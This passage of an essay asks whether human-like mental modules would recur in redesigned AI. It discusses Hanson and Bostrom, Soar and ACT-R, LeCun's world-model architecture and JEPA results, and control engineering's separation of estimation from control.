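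The success of language models undermines Hanson's premise that only brain code is general. He wrote that brains were far more general than anything programmers could achieve, whatever hardware and effort they used. A single language model now answers questions about law and medicine and writes programs. His contrast between integrated brains and modular software is also weaker, because the same parameters in a trained network serve many tasks. A fixed number of parameters may push training towards compact, shared representations, much as limited space pushed evolution. However, the networks that learned addition twice show that training does not always produce them.

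Hanson accepted that artificial code might eventually become as well integrated as brain code. He thought ems might have improved further by then if they came first, but integrated artificial code came before them.

Training a language model takes months, not eons, which supports the commenter who thought designers could outdo evolution's search. But the models learned from text that people wrote, so they started with many of the results of biological and cultural evolution, and they are not evidence that engineers could find an equally good design without human minds to learn from. Training on human text also reduces another advantage that Hanson attributed to human-like minds, their close fit with existing languages, firms and laws. A model trained on contracts and statutes fits those institutions too, at least in part.

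Hanson also proposed a test of his theory. If well-integrated brains write fairly coherent software, then software written by other software should be more modular, less organised and quicker to rot. A commenter confirmed that programmers regenerate such code instead of editing it, for example when a program has generated it from a database description. This is weak support, because programmers would regenerate that code anyway whenever the description changed. Code written by language models would be a better test. Hanson's theory implies it should last longer than the output of older code generators, because it comes from an integrated network.

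Bostrom's points about integration and interfaces still hold. Agents that split up a programming job have produced parts that didn't match, even when both had the full request. FlexOlmo, whose separately trained experts all learn to work with the same public model, is a small-scale version of his common standard. It performed worse than joint training on the same data, so standardisation was possible but probably reduced quality somewhat.

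Bostrom's scenario looks more like existing AI at the level of products. Models from different companies exchange text, and NVIDIA's Switchyard translates between message formats, much like the translator modules in his scenario.

Entrenchment seems weaker for networks than for cells. Developers can replace a whole network with one trained from scratch, whereas evolution has not replaced the cell in this way. Replacing a network is harder once others have built on it. In BAR, the system for updating experts after pretraining, developers would have to retrain every expert if they switched to a new base model.

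### Designs modelled on the mind

Some researchers have copied the mind's division of labour on purpose. John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom began developing Soar in the early 1980s. It keeps a description of the current situation in a working memory and stores much of its knowledge as if–then rules. When its rules do not settle what to do next, Soar creates a sub-goal, and it can save the solution as a new rule.

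ACT-R, developed by the psychologist John Anderson, has separate modules for vision, movement, goals and memory of facts. Each module places a small amount of information in a buffer, and a central set of rules reads the buffers and selects the next step. Researchers use ACT-R to predict how quickly people do a task and what mistakes they make. It was therefore designed to resemble the mind, so the resemblance is not evidence that this division works best for machines.

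In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, proposed a similar division for systems that learn.

| Module | Job |
|---|---|
| Perception | Estimates the current state of the world from sensor data |
| World model | Fills in missing information and predicts the results of possible actions |
| Cost | Rates how bad a state is, using fixed drives and a trained critic that predicts future costs |
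| Actor | Looks for the actions with the lowest predicted cost |
| Short-term memory | Stores past, current and predicted states and their costs |
| Configurator | Adjusts the other modules for the task at hand |

To plan, the actor proposes actions a₀, a₁ and so on. The world model P predicts each new state from the previous state and action, so that sₜ₊₁ = P(sₜ, aₜ). The actor then tries to minimise the total cost

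Σ C(sₜ).

Every module is differentiable, so the system can calculate how a slight change to each action would change the cost. It uses these calculations to improve the plan, carries out the first action or two, and plans again.

Gradients can pass between all the modules, so modules with different functions can be trained together. The design divides work by function but not by subject. LeCun hypothesises that people have one adjustable world model, somewhere in the prefrontal cortex, instead of a separate model for every situation. This would let them apply what they learn in one situation to another.

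LeCun wanted the world model to predict vectors instead of images. In a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, encoders turn an earlier and a later observation into vectors, and a predictor learns to predict the second vector from the first. The encoders can drop details that are hard to predict and don't matter, such as the exact position of leaves beside a road. They could also make prediction trivial by giving every observation the same vector, so training has to reward vectors that keep information.

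Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) acknowledged that much of the design was still undefined, including how to train the critic, build and train the configurator, and use the short-term memory.

### Results by late 2026

Researchers have made the most progress on perception and the world model. Meta's *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a video encoder that the developers froze after pretraining. They then trained a separate 300-million-parameter model to predict how a robot's actions would change the scene. The encoder learned from more than a million hours of video, and the predictor from fewer than 62 hours of robot recordings, according to the survey *World Models* (2026). The system could plan movements for robot arms without training on the specific task. *Meta, l'IA che prevede il mondo* (2026) reports that it completed 65–80% of pick-and-place tasks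 with unfamiliar objects in controlled laboratories.

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and now leads AMI Labs, which has $1.03 billion in funding, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026) reports that he considers large language models a dead end. The Saudi newspaper Okaz, citing TechCrunch, reported that the company was still researching and building and had disclosed no product plans.

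LeCun's 2022 paper also proposed stacking JEPAs so that higher levels predict further ahead. *VJEPA* (2026) notes that this was at first only a concept. In *H-JEPA*, Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026) built a version with up to four levels and trained them together. Each level has its own encoder and predictor, and its steps cover twice as much time as those of the level below. The top level plans a route to the goal. Its first predicted state becomes a sub-goal for the next level down, and the lowest level chooses the movements.

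In a simulated maze, a four-legged robot reached its goal in 18% of trials with a one-level planner and 73% with a three-level planner, which also used less computation. The improvement seems to need both sub-goals and more abstract vectors. The full system succeeded nearly twice as often as a three-level version whose levels all used the same kind of vector. When the researchers used the upper levels only to measure distance from the goal, rather than to set sub-goals, the three-level model succeeded in at most 22% of trials.

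The levels specialised only where the data included things that changed at very different speeds. In the maze, the upper levels kept the robot's position but lost the pose of its legs, which changes much faster and is hard to predict far ahead. When the task was pushing or lifting blocks, everything changed at more similar speeds, and the levels represented much the same things. The three-level system also did badly at pushing blocks, probably because the recordings were too short to give enough training examples.

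The original training method failed completely on real robot videos. The background differed between videos but stayed the same within each one, so the network could predict well by representing the room and ignoring the robot. Zhang and colleagues solved this by also training the network to identify which action had led from one state to the next. They scored its plans against recordings of human-controlled robots but have not yet tested them on a physical robot.

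A later project, described in *WARP-JEPA* (2026), kept the trained hierarchy frozen and replaced only the planner. The original planner samples 25 to 800 action sequences at each level and improves them over 30 to 90 rounds. The new one proposes candidates in a single pass and picks the best.

These experiments use a target image as the goal, so they do not test LeCun's fixed drives, his critic or his configurator. The configurator may be the hardest of these to build, because it has to adapt all the other modules to each new task.

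### Functions that keep returning

Other companies also separate prediction from action. ETN's *Kielimallit eivät riitä roboteille* describes how General Intuition uses a world model to predict what turning a steering wheel will do and an action model to decide how to turn it. Odyssey connects one world model to a specialised controller for each use, according to Inc. Russia. Odyssey says a controller trained on about two hours of one video game could play another without further training.

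World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) presents a more unified design, a single model for text, images, video and 3D scenes. The company claims Atlas beats models specialised for 3D reconstruction. But its main uses are generating, reconstructing and simulating scenes, so it does not show that one network should also choose actions.

Perception, memory and planning appear in some form in all the complete agents described here, including those built on language models. A language-model agent may take in images through an encoder, keep its history as text and plan by writing out steps. But designers of AI systems often know the same psychology and neuroscience, both of which LeCun drew on, and this weakens the agreement between their designs as evidence that human-like modules would survive redesign.

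Control engineering provides more independent evidence, because its mathematics makes no reference to brains. Suppose a machine's state changes linearly with its previous state and its actions, all the noise is Gaussian, and the cost is quadratic. The best action is then

u = −K·x̂,

where x̂ is the best estimate of the state from all measurements so far, and K is a matrix that engineers calculate as if they knew the state exactly. They can design the estimator and the controller separately without making the result any worse. The estimator does the work of perception and memory, and it uses a model of the machine to predict the next state.

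Outside these conditions, a strict separation can make the system worse. For example, a robot may need to move its camera to see behind a box. A controller that receives only the best guess about what is there, and not how uncertain that guess is, has no basis for moving the camera.

These functions therefore probably recur because of the task. Any agent that acts over time with incomplete information has to estimate what is happening, remember what it can no longer see and choose what to do next. H-JEPA offers some further support. Zhang and colleagues note that higher areas of the cortex represent slower changes. Their network developed a similar pattern without any nerve fibres, but only when the data contained both fast and slow changes. They imposed the levels and the time steps, so the network learned only what to represent at each level.

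A human mental function can reappear in AI without a separate module, since a language model can use the same layers to interpret a request and plan a response. The most distinctively human features are much less likely to reappear. LeCun's design includes fixed drives, but engineers would choose them. A system could keep perception, memory and planning without needing humour, friendship or play, which Bostrom thinks are among the activities that give human life much of its meaning.
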